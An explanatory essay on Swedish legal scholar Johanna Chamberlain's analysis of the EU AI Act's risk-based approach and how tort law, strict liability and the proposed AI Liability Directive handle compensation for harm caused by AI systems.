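# Johanna Chamberlain on the EU AI Act and civil liability for harm caused by AI

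## Who is Johanna Chamberlain, and how does she connect the AI Act to tort law?

Johanna Chamberlain is a Swedish legal scholar at Uppsala University who specialises in tort law, which decides when someone who causes harm outside a contract must pay compensation. Her 2020 doctoral thesis, on damages as a protection for personal data and private life, helped her win the award reported in Uppsala University's *Johanna Chamberlain receives 2024 Stig Strömholm Prize*. She then moved to the university's business studies department for a postdoctoral project on AI and the financial markets, analysing the EU's emerging rules on risk and liability. According to Uppsala University's *Lectures with new associate professors at the Faculty of Law* (2024), she returned to the law department in September 2024 to study compensation for pollution by PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. She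 is now docent (a Swedish title that ranks above the doctorate) and senior lecturer in private law. Her latest book, on PFAS rather than AI, came out in December 2025 and is the subject of Uppsala University's *PFAS contamination does not have to be time-barred* (2026).

Her main work on AI is an article, *The Risk-Based Approach of the European Union's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2022), written while the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) was still a proposal. In it she examines what tort law, with its long practice in judging risks, could contribute to a law that sorts AI systems by risk. In November 2022 she also published *A short genealogy of risk and trust in EU law*. The other six pieces in Lawpub's list *Articles by Johanna Chamberlain*, which runs to January 2024, deal with data protection or privacy. That background shows in her work on AI, where her usual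 comparison for the AI Act is the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

Chamberlain's article considers the AI Act and tort law together. The Act imposes duties before anyone is harmed. A provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under their own name, must meet certain requirements before a high-risk system goes on sale, and authorities can fine those who do not. Tort law applies once harm is done, and usually results in one party paying another. Chamberlain noted that the proposal for the Act had no rules on liability, and the version the EU adopted in June 2024 gives victims no right to compensation either. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, finds that the Act gives individuals only two rudimentary rights: to complain to a supervisory authority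 and to get an explanation of certain decisions. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening system can therefore report the matter and ask for reasons, but must rely on other law for compensation. In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra complain that attention to the AI Act has overshadowed this other law.

### How tort law weighs risk

Under fault-based liability, a person pays only if they acted carelessly or intentionally. Chamberlain describes a common two-part test for carelessness, or negligence. The court first establishes how likely damage was, how extensive it could have been, what else the person could have done, and whether the person was able to realise all this. It then weighs the first two factors against the last two. Roughly, the more likely and serious the damage, and the easier it was to foresee and avoid, the stronger the case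 for negligence.

One of her examples is a person kicking a ball in a park. She asks whether there was a risk of hitting someone outside the game, but doesn't describe the surroundings. The legal answer changes with the circumstances, even if the kick is the same. On an empty field, for example, there was hardly any risk, but beside a crowded playground there was, and the player could see the children and could have moved.

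Under strict liability, whoever the law names as responsible pays for the damage even if they did nothing wrong, though the victim must still show the harm and its link to the activity or product. Lawmakers have traditionally reserved this for dangerous enterprises such as industry and transport, but it also covers military shooting exercises and dog owners. It does not apply to cat owners, and Chamberlain explains in a footnote that dogs can do more damage and that people can control dogs. Lawmakers assess the risk once for a whole class of activity, whereas in a negligence case a judge must assess it for each accident. Lawmakers have to decide whether the activity is dangerous enough for strict liability, and whether society can do without the suppliers that the heavier liability might drive away.

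### The four tiers of the AI Act

The 2021 proposal divided AI systems into four tiers, often drawn as a pyramid with the most dangerous systems at the top. The table follows Chamberlain's description of these tiers.

| Tier | What belongs there | Consequence under the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Subliminal manipulation; exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children; social scoring by public authorities; live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban |
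| High risk | Safety components of products that already need a third-party check, such as machines, medical devices and toys; stand-alone systems on a list that includes education, employment, public services, border control and law enforcement | Access to the market only after a conformity assessment, with mandatory safety measures, a CE mark and later supervision |
| Limited risk | Systems that interact with people, detect emotions, categorise people by biometric data or produce deep fakes | Duty to inform people |
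| Minimal risk | Everything else, such as spam filters and computer games | No duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

She also puts chatbots and customer service systems in the bottom tier, although she describes the limited-risk tier as covering systems that interact with people, as chatbots do. Her argument doesn't depend on this classification.

Chamberlain remarks that the proposal in effect ranks the banned practices in its top tier as riskier than handling electricity, running railways or blasting with dynamite, which the law commonly permits under strict liability. The comparison is limited because social scoring is banned for conflicting with values such as dignity and privacy, not for the number of injuries it is expected to cause, while dynamite is legal even though it can kill bystanders. Chamberlain partly concedes this when she writes that the objects of protection have shifted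 from the physical to the intangible, which makes them harder to understand and regulate.

She is more worried about the drafting. The proposal lists what is forbidden, so a harmful practice that nobody thought of stays outside the ban. The GDPR instead lists the conditions under which anyone may process personal data. Ebers recounts that during the negotiations the Council and the European Parliament proposed further prohibitions, with little or no justification for the choice. This gives her worry some support, because if lawmakers wanted to extend the list so soon, the first version probably did have gaps. A practice missing from the list may still be unlawful under data protection law, and a court may hold the person behind it liable in negligence.

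The adopted Act keeps the four tiers but replaces the proposal's term "user" with "deployer" for anyone who uses a system in a professional capacity. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. In 2022 Chamberlain wrote that risk was not a legal concept, but Article 3 of the Act now defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Those are the first two factors in her negligence test. The definition does not include the other two, which are the alternatives open to the person and the ability to foresee the danger.

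### Can lawmakers fix risk in advance?

A court can judge how risky the kick was after learning where the player stood, but the EU had to judge how risky a recruitment system is before anyone knew which company would use it, on whom, or with how much care. Chamberlain questions whether risk assessed this way can be fair, because risk depends on every circumstance of a situation and people differ in what they perceive as risky.

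Chamberlain argues on pragmatic grounds that standardisation is necessary, because the risks of AI systems are largely unknown and nobody can describe them all, even in an insurance contract. She considers the alternative, a general rule that anyone who causes harm by using an AI system without sufficient care must pay. Under that rule, people would interpret "sufficient care" differently, some would experiment, and a court would examine their conduct only after damage of unknown extent. She finds this acceptable for pure accidents, such as a smashed vase. But she argues that cases involving AI always have one known element, the AI system itself, and that lawmakers have judged such systems so risky that their use must be regulated beforehand.

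This last step is the weakest. The presence of AI cannot by itself justify rules in advance, because by her own account most AI systems are in the bottom tier and carry no duties. But lawmakers can know beforehand what a system is used for, such as ranking job applicants or controlling a machine. The argument holds if it is based on use, and it then brings the Act closer to strict liability than to negligence, since strict liability also applies to kinds of activity that lawmakers select in advance. Chamberlain sees the similarity too, though she has reservations about making operators of high-risk systems strictly liable.

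The choice is also less stark than she makes it, because duties under the Act do not displace negligence. A court can still find that a hospital used a properly assessed system carelessly. Fixed tiers would be most unfair to a victim or a defendant if the right to compensation depended on them, but it does not under the AI Act alone.

Chamberlain accepts fixed risk categories but denies that they exclude a weighing of interests. In her reading, the EU weighed benefits against risks for each tier. It found the risks of the banned practices too great whatever their benefits, and it allowed high-risk systems because their benefits justify a certain level of risk, provided that controls are in place. She thinks the categories need constant monitoring and adjustment, and asks who can guarantee that nobody will ever use data from video games or spam filters to profile people.

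For limited-risk systems, the weighing led to a duty to inform, which Chamberlain connects to assumption of risk. A person who agrees to play in a football match accepts some danger of injury, and this limits their prospect of damages to some extent. Swedish law allows people to consent to minor assault but not to assault of the ordinary degree, and she cites a 2018 Supreme Court case about violence in an ice hockey game. The court has to establish what the injured person accepted and whether the other player went beyond it. At first she doubts that anyone can assume the risks of AI, given the bans and restrictions. Later she suggests that the transparency duties could make the question open to discussion, because informed people can make informed choices.

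She does not take the idea further. One obstacle is that a hockey player knows what injuries the game can cause, while a customer who is told only that they are talking to a machine does not learn what may go wrong. If acceptance covers only the dangers a person had in mind, such a notice would rarely be enough to reduce a claim.

### Article 6(3) and the return of individual assessment

The adopted Act contains an exception that was not in the proposal she examined. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This can apply where the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, checks earlier decisions for patterns without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Ebers's examples include tools that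 find duplicates in a dataset or improve the language of a text. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The exemption brings back some individual judgement, since someone has to examine an actual product, but it is very different from the negligence test. The provider assesses the system's intended task and documents the assessment before the system is on the market. In a negligence case, a judge examines a single event after it has happened, with evidence from both sides. A provider can also use the exemption only to argue that a listed system is not high-risk. No one can use it to have an unlisted system classed as high-risk because of what it did in a particular workplace; for that, the Commission has to amend the list.

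The duties themselves leave more room to consider circumstances. Human oversight of a high-risk system must be proportionate to its risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use, and the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a figure. Ebers recommends using this open wording to treat predictable software more leniently than systems that learn from data. If authorities follow that advice, the answer to Chamberlain's question about fairness will depend less on the risk tiers and more on how strictly authorities interpret the duties within each tier.

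### Ebers's harsher view

Ebers supports risk-based regulation, as Chamberlain does, but he denies that the AI Act is truly risk-based. He argues that the high-risk list includes systems because of the sector they are used in, regardless of the danger they pose, so the provider of a harmless tool has to prove that it deserves an exemption. Some risky systems fall outside the high-risk tier, such as robots that talk with elderly people in care and do not qualify as medical devices. He also finds little evidence behind the categories. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations with closed questions, and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. He concludes that the tiers are a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

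Chamberlain says that the EU weighed the benefits of AI within every tier, but Ebers says that the Act does not consider benefits alongside risks, unlike the EU's medical devices regulation, under which a manufacturer may defend a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. They are partly discussing different things. She is describing a judgement that lawmakers made when they drew up the tiers, while he is looking for a test that companies and authorities can apply now. Even so, she infers the weighing from the structure of the tiers and cites no record of it, whereas he can point to the thin evidence on which the Commission worked. He also overstates his case a little because, as he acknowledges, Article 7 obliges the Commission to consider benefits when it changes the high-risk list. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body with an interest in lighter rules,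 supported his research, though he describes the work as independent.

Another of Ebers's objections matters more for tort law. He writes that risk regulation usually assesses risk across society as a whole, so the average can hide serious harm to one individual. He concludes that a risk-based approach is hard to reconcile with fundamental rights. Chamberlain's article suggests instead that if rules made in advance will always fail to protect some individuals, a law that compensates individuals afterwards is also needed.

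### Risk, uncertainty and trust

Chamberlain returned to the concept of risk in *Defining Risk and Promoting Trust in AI Systems*, a chapter written with Andreas Kotsios, a university lecturer, for *EU Law in the Digital Age* (2025), edited by Maria Bergström and Valsamis Mitsilegas. According to the chapter's abstract, the EU reasons that people will trust AI, and AI services will move freely in the internal market, only if the law controls the risks. Chamberlain and Kotsios call risk and trust broad notions that are not necessarily legal ones, and find them "rather problematic" as they enter the law. They also criticise the EU's approach, emphasising the difference between risk and uncertainty.

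Economists have long distinguished risk, which has a known probability, like the share of houses that burn down in a year, from uncertainty, whose probability nobody can calculate. The abstract does not state what the authors conclude from this distinction, but it bears directly on Chamberlain's 2022 article, which defended fixed categories on the ground that the risks of AI are largely unknown. If they are unknown, they are uncertainties, and nobody can calculate the probability that the Act's own definition of risk requires. The tiers are then policy judgements rather than measurements, which is close to what Ebers says of them.

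The problem is clearest in the rules for general-purpose models, which came after Chamberlain's article. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a number that measures neither the probability of harm nor its severity. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that this category makes uncertainty part of the law instead of resolving it.

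## Should high-risk AI carry strict liability?

Six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Parliament set out how people harmed by AI should get compensation. In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a full draft. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. But Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, and in 2022 the Commission chose a fault-based directive instead. Chamberlain gives the resolution more space than either of the later directives because it makes liability depend on risk.

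### What the Parliament proposed

The draft regulation places liability on the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of an AI system and benefits from running it, such as a company that sends out delivery robots. The term also covers a "backend" operator, which continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. The European Parliament compared operators to car owners. It reasoned that bystanders usually have no contract with the operator and would struggle to prove that the operator had been careless. If a system has several operators, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and that operator can then recover shares from the others.

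A system is high-risk under the draft if, when operating autonomously, it has a significant potential to harm people at random and beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Whether the potential is significant depends on how severe and likely the harm is, how autonomously the system decides, and how and where people use it. A recital illustrates randomness with a machine starting work in a public square, where most of the people it might hurt are unknown, whereas surgery in a hospital involves a particular patient who has normally consented. The Commission would keep an exhaustive list of high-risk systems in an annex, which the Parliament left blank, and review it at least every six months with advice from national experts and stakeholders.

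Operators of listed systems would have to pay even if they had taken every care, and could not defend themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They would escape liability only if the harm was due to force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) or was solely the victim's fault. A victim who was partly at fault would receive less compensation. Operators would also need liability insurance. Compensation could not exceed €2 million for death or injury, or €1 million for property damage and certain immaterial harm.

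For every other AI system, liability would depend on fault, but the court would presume fault unless the operator proved otherwise. National law would set the amount of compensation, so the caps would not apply. A severely injured person could therefore recover more from the operator of an unlisted system than from the operator of a listed one.

### One accident under three rules

Suppose a courier company's delivery robot swerves on the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg, costing her €40,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The table shows whether the company pays, assuming the Commission has listed such robots for strict liability.

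| What the evidence shows | Strict liability | Presumed fault | Ordinary negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company carelessly skipped an update that would have prevented the swerve | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Nobody can establish whether the company looked after the robot properly | Pays | Pays | Does not pay |
| The company proves that it took due care | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |

Under strict liability the pedestrian has to prove only that the robot injured her. Under presumed fault she proves the same, and the company must then show that it chose a suitable robot for the task, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. In an ordinary negligence case she would have to find out what the company did wrong, probably from maintenance records the company holds.

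The presumption therefore helps her when evidence is missing, and strict liability also helps her when the company was careful. If the company was careful, she could still sue the manufacturer under product liability law, but only if the robot was defective. The draft also has a rule for sabotage of unlisted systems. If a hacker made the robot swerve and can't be traced, the company pays.

### Why Chamberlain calls it radical

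Chamberlain thinks the EU's reasons for permitting high-risk AI under conditions closely resemble the traditional case for strict liability. She notes that strict liability spreads the cost of accidents and places it on those with the most knowledge and control. Yet she calls the Parliament's proposal "quite radical", because it means deciding in advance that all high-risk AI systems resemble dangerous activities. The category is new, strict liability in a new area is always controversial, and attitudes to it differ significantly between Member States. Her concern about driving away useful suppliers applies here too.

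Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina in Germany, sees strict liability's effect on supply as an advantage. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, points out that strict liability affects how much of an activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it. Under a negligence rule, a careful courier company pays for no accidents, whether it runs ten robots or ten thousand. Under strict liability, each additional robot adds to its expected costs, so it may run fewer. Chamberlain's worry is justified where a service has benefits that its supplier cannot charge for, because the supplier may then withdraw a service worth more to society than the harm it causes. Hacker partly allows for this by proposing that small and medium-sized companies face only presumed fault for the first three years after a product's launch.

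Member States' differing traditions make a common EU rule harder to agree on, as Chamberlain suggests, but they also make it more useful to a company that operates in several countries. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, treats these differences as a reason for a common rule. He expects national laws to diverge further without one, and mentions German legislation on automated driving and an Italian bill on AI.

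### Two misreadings of the resolution

The Parliament wanted to list high-risk systems in an annex to its own draft regulation on liability, as Article 4 of that draft makes clear. Chamberlain mistakenly places the annex in the AI regulation. The AI Act proposal did not exist yet, and Bertolini also notes that the Parliament could not have taken the proposal's definitions into account.

The mistake makes the proposal look more sweeping than it was. The AI Act's list includes recruitment and education, where a system typically assesses identified people. The Parliament was thinking mainly of autonomous machines operating among strangers, and described the technology that would need compulsory insurance as still very rare. It might never have added a CV-screening tool to its annex, although a recital does mention biased recruitment decisions among the severe harms that AI can cause. Chamberlain's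 criticism still has some support, because the Parliament left the annex blank and so asked for strict liability without naming any system it would apply to.

Chamberlain also asks who would assess the risk, since an operator or provider might have a stake in the result. She points to the independent bodies that check products under the AI Act as possible assessors. Under the Parliament's scheme, the Commission would decide which systems are high-risk, so a company could not classify its own.

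Chamberlain also misreads the resolution when she writes that minimal-risk systems would remain under the traditional negligence test. The resolution has no minimal-risk tier, and under paragraph 20 and Article 8 the presumption of fault covers every system that is not on the high-risk list. Because the draft also treats consumers as possible operators, someone whose robot vacuum cleaner trips a guest might have to prove that they had chosen, monitored and updated it properly. Hacker would exempt consumers from this presumption. Bertolini objects to having any special rules for unlisted systems, because the legal definition of AI is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush. He argues that as AI spreads, these rules would gradually replace most of national tort law. The resolution was therefore probably stricter on the most harmless systems than Chamberlain thought, as well as narrower on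 the most dangerous ones.

In paragraph 21, the Parliament also proposed strict liability for any system that the Commission had not yet assessed, if the system caused repeated incidents with serious harm. A later decision to list the system would apply retroactively from the first such incident. The proposal responds to the concern that a fixed list will miss new dangers, but an operator could not have known at the time of the first incident that strict liability would apply. The draft regulation contains no article that implements the proposal.

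### Insurance against unknown risks

A right to compensation is worth little if the operator has no money, so Chamberlain considers compulsory insurance a normal part of strict liability. Businesses can insure against liability more easily than individuals can cope with the risk of injury, and customers share the cost through higher prices. She asks how insurance will work when the risks of AI are largely unknown, and answers that insurers have always worked with imagined scenarios and that many existing policies probably cover AI already.

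This is too optimistic. An insurer may be able to imagine a robot accident without knowing what to charge for it, and Chamberlain herself notes that the price of insurance depends on the risk statisticians calculate. The European Parliament was more cautious, acknowledging that a lack of data makes it difficult to design new policies. It feared that the market alone would produce uniform cover at disproportionately high premiums. It rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme to fill the gaps and asked the Commission to work with insurers. In the draft's recitals, it also encouraged Member States to set up temporary funds for exceptional events in which the damage far exceeds the caps.

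The caps make insurance easier, because an insurer knows the most it might pay for injuries from one operation of a system, even if it can only guess how often accidents will happen. But they can leave victims with less than they lost. If one robot accident injures three people and each loses €1 million, they have to share €2 million and get about €667,000 each. Hacker also supports caps, and suggests subsidising the premiums of small and medium-sized companies.

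### Immaterial harm and the GDPR

Chamberlain thinks that immaterial harm, such as loss of privacy or dignity, could become the most common harm that AI causes. Swedish law compensates financial loss without a special rule, but it compensates immaterial harm only if the victim has a specific legal basis for the claim. A person wrongly profiled by an AI system could therefore prove what happened and still receive nothing. Chamberlain concludes that a rule on immaterial harm may well be justified for AI. Her model is Article 82 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation for material and non-material damage.

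The Parliament did not go that far. Its draft covers immaterial harm only if it is significant and leads to a verifiable economic loss. A data protection case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *Österreichische Post* (2023, C-300/21), shows the effect of this condition. An Austrian company had used an algorithm to infer which political party a man was likely to favour, without his consent. It did not pass the information on, but he felt upset and exposed, and claimed €1,000. The court held that a person is entitled to compensation only if a breach of the GDPR caused them damage. It added in its press release, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. The man could therefore still succeed under the GDPR if the Austrian courts accepted that his distress was damage. Under the Parliament's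 draft he would have no claim, because he had lost no money.

Chamberlain describes Article 82 as strict liability, though she compares it with the Parliament's rule of presumed fault because the defendant can escape liability under both. Her reading was reasonable in 2022, since Article 82 does not mention fault and exempts a company only if the company proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. None of the three conditions in C-300/21 refers to fault either.

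The CJEU rejected this reading on 21 December 2023, in case C-667/21. Buzzoni explains in *One, Two, Three… Fault?* (2024) that the court decided liability under Article 82 requires fault, which is presumed unless the company proves otherwise. The court's Advocate General had argued for strict liability. Buzzoni finds the decision hard to reconcile with a ruling from the previous week, in which the court had described a breach, damage and a causal link as enough for liability. According to *Article 82 GDPR* (2024), a summary by the law firm Houthoff, the court also held that the degree of fault does not affect the amount of compensation for non-material damage.

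Chamberlain's label for Article 82 of the GDPR is therefore out of date, but her comparison is now stronger, because Article 82 and Article 8 of the Parliament's draft both presume fault. A GDPR claimant must still show that the company broke the regulation, whereas a victim under the draft would only have to show that the AI system caused the harm.

### Systems that are supposed to reject people

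Hacker divides high-risk AI into two groups and would apply strict liability to only one. "Illegitimate-harm" models, such as self-driving cars and medical AI, should not hurt anyone when they work correctly, and he would make their developers and professional users strictly liable, with a cap. "Legitimate-harm" models, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, unavoidably disadvantage some people. If a hundred people apply for one job, even a perfect screening tool will reject ninety-nine of them, and making the employer pay for every loss the tool caused would punish it for using a tool that works. For these models, he would have courts presume that the system was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the harm. The company could rebut the presumption by disclosing information about the training data, the fairness tests and how they apply to the individual case.

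The distinction resolves much of Chamberlain's objection to treating all high-risk systems alike. Operating a delivery robot belongs with the dangerous activities for which lawmakers created strict liability. With a recruitment tool, the question is whether a particular rejection was justified, and a court cannot decide that without examining how the tool worked. Hacker also warns against simply copying the AI Act's high-risk category into liability law, because a system's risk to society can differ from its risk to an individual.

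The boundary is less clear than it looks in Hacker's main examples. A hospital system that allocates scarce intensive care beds is medical AI, but it has to give some patients lower priority than others. Hacker suggests that harm counts as unavoidable if it would follow from more than, say, 20 percent of a system's outputs even with perfect predictions. His paper attaches this figure to the illegitimate-harm group, evidently by mistake. With a 20 percent threshold, a fraud detector that correctly stops 2 percent of insurance claims would fall under strict liability, and its operator might have to compensate fraudsters. The system's purpose would be a better test than the percentage of people it turns away.

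### One operator or several?

Bertolini argues for strict liability for all high-risk systems. He writes that those who control a system and profit from it should treat the harm as a business cost and cover it through insurance and prices. Victims would no longer have to prove fault or a defect, which would make lawsuits cheaper and their results easier to predict. He presents this as the systematic view of experts, though one of the works he relies on is his own 2020 study for the same committee. He also cites a dissenter, the German tort lawyer Gerhard Wagner, on whether the Parliament's rule would be simple to apply.

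Bertolini praises the Parliament's draft as truly strict but thinks it names too many possible defendants. In one of his examples, a man with a robotic arm drives off the road and dies. The man may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have maintained it badly. Bertolini argues that making all the operators liable together does not solve this, because it is fair only if each of them contributed to the accident, and nobody knows whether they did. He would have the victim claim from a single operator, who could then seek repayment from others in the supply chain.

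This also qualifies Chamberlain's remark that strict liability solves complex issues of causation. Strict liability removes the need to connect the harm to somebody's carelessness, but someone still has to show that the AI system caused it. Causation is easy to show when a robot hits a pedestrian but very hard when a person and a machine steer together. Making a single operator liable, as Bertolini proposes, would settle whom the victim should sue but not what caused the crash. He also weakens the idea by suggesting that the law could replace "operator" with both the provider and the deployer under the AI Act, since victims would again face two possible defendants.

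Bertolini is willing to use the AI Act's high-risk category to decide which systems to include, for the sake of consistency, although, like Ebers, he thinks it reflects policy choices rather than measured risk. He gives the example of two industrial robots that do similar work and use AI to avoid obstacles. The AI Act may treat only one of them as high-risk, because only that one needs an outside certifier. A worker injured by that robot would have a strict liability claim, while a colleague injured by the other might have to prove fault. Bertolini proposes an official procedure to confirm how each system is classified. That would tell both workers which liability rule applies to them, but it would not make the difference any more justified.

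## How would the AI Liability Directive have turned breaches of the AI Act into evidence?

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission answered the Parliament's resolution with a more cautious proposal, the AI Liability Directive. It kept fault-based liability and changed only how a victim could prove a claim. The AI Act requires companies to document and log how high-risk systems work, but gives injured people no right to see those records. The Commission also saw a problem with causation. If an AI system comes between a company's carelessness and the harm, the victim may have to prove that a particular mistake led to a particular output, even though nobody can explain how the system produced it.

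The directive covered non-contractual claims for damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. It created no new right to compensation, so a victim still needed a claim under national law or other EU law. Member States could keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims.

### Article 3: access to the records

Article 3, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have let a national court order a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. The claimant would have had to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. Someone who had not yet sued could also have applied, but only after the provider or deployer had refused a direct request. The court would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

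If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have had to presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. A provider that withheld its training records would then have had to show that its data met the legal standard. Refusing a private request made before any court order would not have triggered the presumption.

Li and Schütte, in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* (2024), doubt that the article would have worked when someone other than the defendant held the evidence. A patient who sues a hospital for supervising a diagnostic tool badly may need logs that the tool's developer keeps. The presumption would not apply to the developer, which is not the defendant, and Li and Schütte conclude that nothing could break the deadlock. That goes too far, because national courts already have means of enforcing their orders, as stated in the proposal's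 recitals. The presumption was supposed to spare victims the delay and cost of using them.

Under Article 3, victims would have needed only a plausible claim and a suspected AI system to seek evidence. That is less than Li and Schütte suggest when they describe a paradox in which victims must prove that an AI system harmed them before they can get the evidence to prove it.

### Article 4: from the breach to the output

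A person harmed by AI has to prove two causal links, one from the defendant's fault to the system's output and another from the output to the damage. Under Article 4 of the directive, courts would have presumed the first link but not the second, and only under certain conditions.

The claimant had to prove fault or rely on the presumption in Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred, and it had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. The Commission's recitals give the example of a system that causes damage outside the area it should have been limited to. Failing to register a system with an authority would not count, because registration does not affect what the system does. The claimant also had to prove that the output caused the damage.

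Against the provider of a high-risk system, only five breaches of the AI Act counted:

- training, validation or testing data that did not meet the quality criteria;
- a design that was not transparent enough;
- a design that did not allow effective human oversight;
- inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity;
- failure to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system immediately.

Deployers would have been at fault if they ignored the instructions for use, failed to monitor the system or suspend it when necessary, or gave it input data that was irrelevant to its purpose. The article that lists these grounds does not say the list is complete, and recital 26 would have allowed a court to base a deployer's fault on other duties in EU or national law. Li and Schütte nevertheless treat the list as complete.

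The defendant could keep the presumption from applying to a high-risk system by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. This would have given companies a reason to keep good logs and hand them over. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) explains that once the presumption applied, the defendant could still rebut it, for example by proving that something else caused the damage.

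The directive would have given private individuals more protection. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set operating conditions that they were required and able to set. It would not have applied to someone who bought a robot vacuum cleaner and simply switched it on.

### A rejected job applicant

A software company trains a recruitment tool on past hiring decisions by firms that employed few people over 50. It doesn't check the data for bias, which breaches the AI Act's data-quality duty. An employer sets the tool to reject everyone below a certain score. A 55-year-old accountant scores below the cutoff, is automatically rejected, and sues the software company.

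| What she needs | Without the directive | With the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the training data | National rules on evidence decide whether she gets them | A court can order disclosure if her claim is plausible |
| Proof that the company broke the data-quality duty | She must supply it | She must supply it, unless the company defies a disclosure order |
| Proof that the breach lowered her score | She must supply it | The court presumes it, if the breach was reasonably likely to affect the score |
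| Proof that the low score caused her loss | She must supply it | She must supply it |
| A loss that the law compensates | National law decides | National law decides |

The directive would help the accountant most on the third point. She would probably otherwise need an expert to work out how the skewed data affected her own score. Under the directive, the company would have to show that the data made no difference, perhaps by showing that a version of the tool trained on sound data also gave her a low score.

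Her claim could still fail if she cannot show a harm that the law compensates. If a fair tool would have ranked her thirtieth out of 200 applicants, she would not have got the job anyway and has lost no salary. If she would have been hired, her lost salary is a purely financial loss, which tort law is reluctant to compensate, as Li and Schütte note. If she claims for humiliation instead, that is immaterial harm, and compensation for it in Sweden needs a specific legal basis. Discrimination law might provide one, though the usual defendant there is the employer, not the company that wrote the software. The Commission acknowledged that compensation for violations of dignity or equality would depend on each Member State's law. Two applicants with identical evidence against the same tool could therefore get different results in different countries.

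The automatic rejection also matters because Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that causation is then no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is doubtful when a recruiter looks at hundreds of scores and follows nearly all of them, because a biased score may then decide the outcome as surely as an automatic rejection would. Li and Schütte seem to read the exclusion more narrowly. In their example, a doctor misjudges a diagnostic tool's advice. The directive would not cover a claim against the doctor for that misjudgement, but it would cover a fault-based claim against the tool's provider. By the same reasoning, the accountant could still use the presumption against the software company if a recruiter had made the final decision. The text of the recital, however, supports a broader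 reading of the exclusion.

### What compliance was worth

A provider that fulfilled all five listed duties would have avoided the presumption of causation, but could still have been liable. The directive left the definition of fault to national law, so the accountant could still argue that the company had been careless in some other way. She would then have to prove the causal link herself. The company might reply that the AI Act fully harmonises the requirements for high-risk systems, and that a national court cannot demand more. Under Recital 26, only a breach of those requirements can establish a provider's fault, but this applies only to claims that use the presumption.

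Following the tool's instructions exactly would have given the employer only limited protection, because a court could still have found that it had breached another duty of care, such as a duty to choose a suitable system for the task or to avoid using it on certain groups of people.

A breach also did not always amount to fault. Li and Schütte note that some Member States also require a subjective element, such as culpability. In those countries, the accountant could use the breach of the data-quality duty to get the presumption of causation, but would still have to prove separately that the company was to blame for the breach. According to the recitals, the directive does not harmonise the conditions for establishing fault, which supports this interpretation. The obstacle may be smaller in practice, since a company that skipped a mandatory check on its data would find it hard to present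 itself as blameless.

### Did risk categories matter?

Chamberlain commented only briefly on the directive. She wrote that easing the plaintiff's burden of proof was a central theme of both this proposal and the proposal for a revised Product Liability Directive, published on the same day, and that neither focused primarily on AI risk categories. She was right about the purpose, since the Commission described its approach as a set of targeted measures on proof and wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed in other ways.

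The AI Act's categories would have strongly influenced how the AI Liability Directive worked. Only providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to disclose evidence, so only they could have faced a presumption of breach for refusing. The presumption of causation would also have been easier to obtain against them. For any other system, the claimant would first have had to persuade the court that proving the causal link was excessively difficult, and would have had no right to disclosure under the directive to help with this.

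High-risk status helped victims in some respects but limited the breaches they could rely on. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could use only the five listed breaches, whereas one suing the provider of a spam filter could use a breach of any duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage.

Noto La Diega and Bezerra call the directive's reliance on risk misplaced, because tort law applies after the risk has turned into harm. The Commission had a practical reason for using the high-risk category in Article 3. The AI Act requires detailed records only for high-risk systems, and a general disclosure duty would have pushed the makers of harmless software to keep similar records. That reason is less convincing for the presumption of causation, since a system outside the high-risk category can be just as difficult to explain.

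The directive would therefore have made Chamberlain's question about the fairness of fixed categories more pressing. Ebers gives the example of robots that talk with elderly people in care. If such a robot is not high-risk, a resident harmed by it could not have used Article 3 to see its records, however serious the injury. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Commission updated the proposal in July 2024 to match the AI Act's final wording, which included the exemption in Article 6(3). A provider that judged its own recruitment tool to be exempt might then also have avoided disclosure, unless a court disagreed.

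### A small step, and the case for taking it

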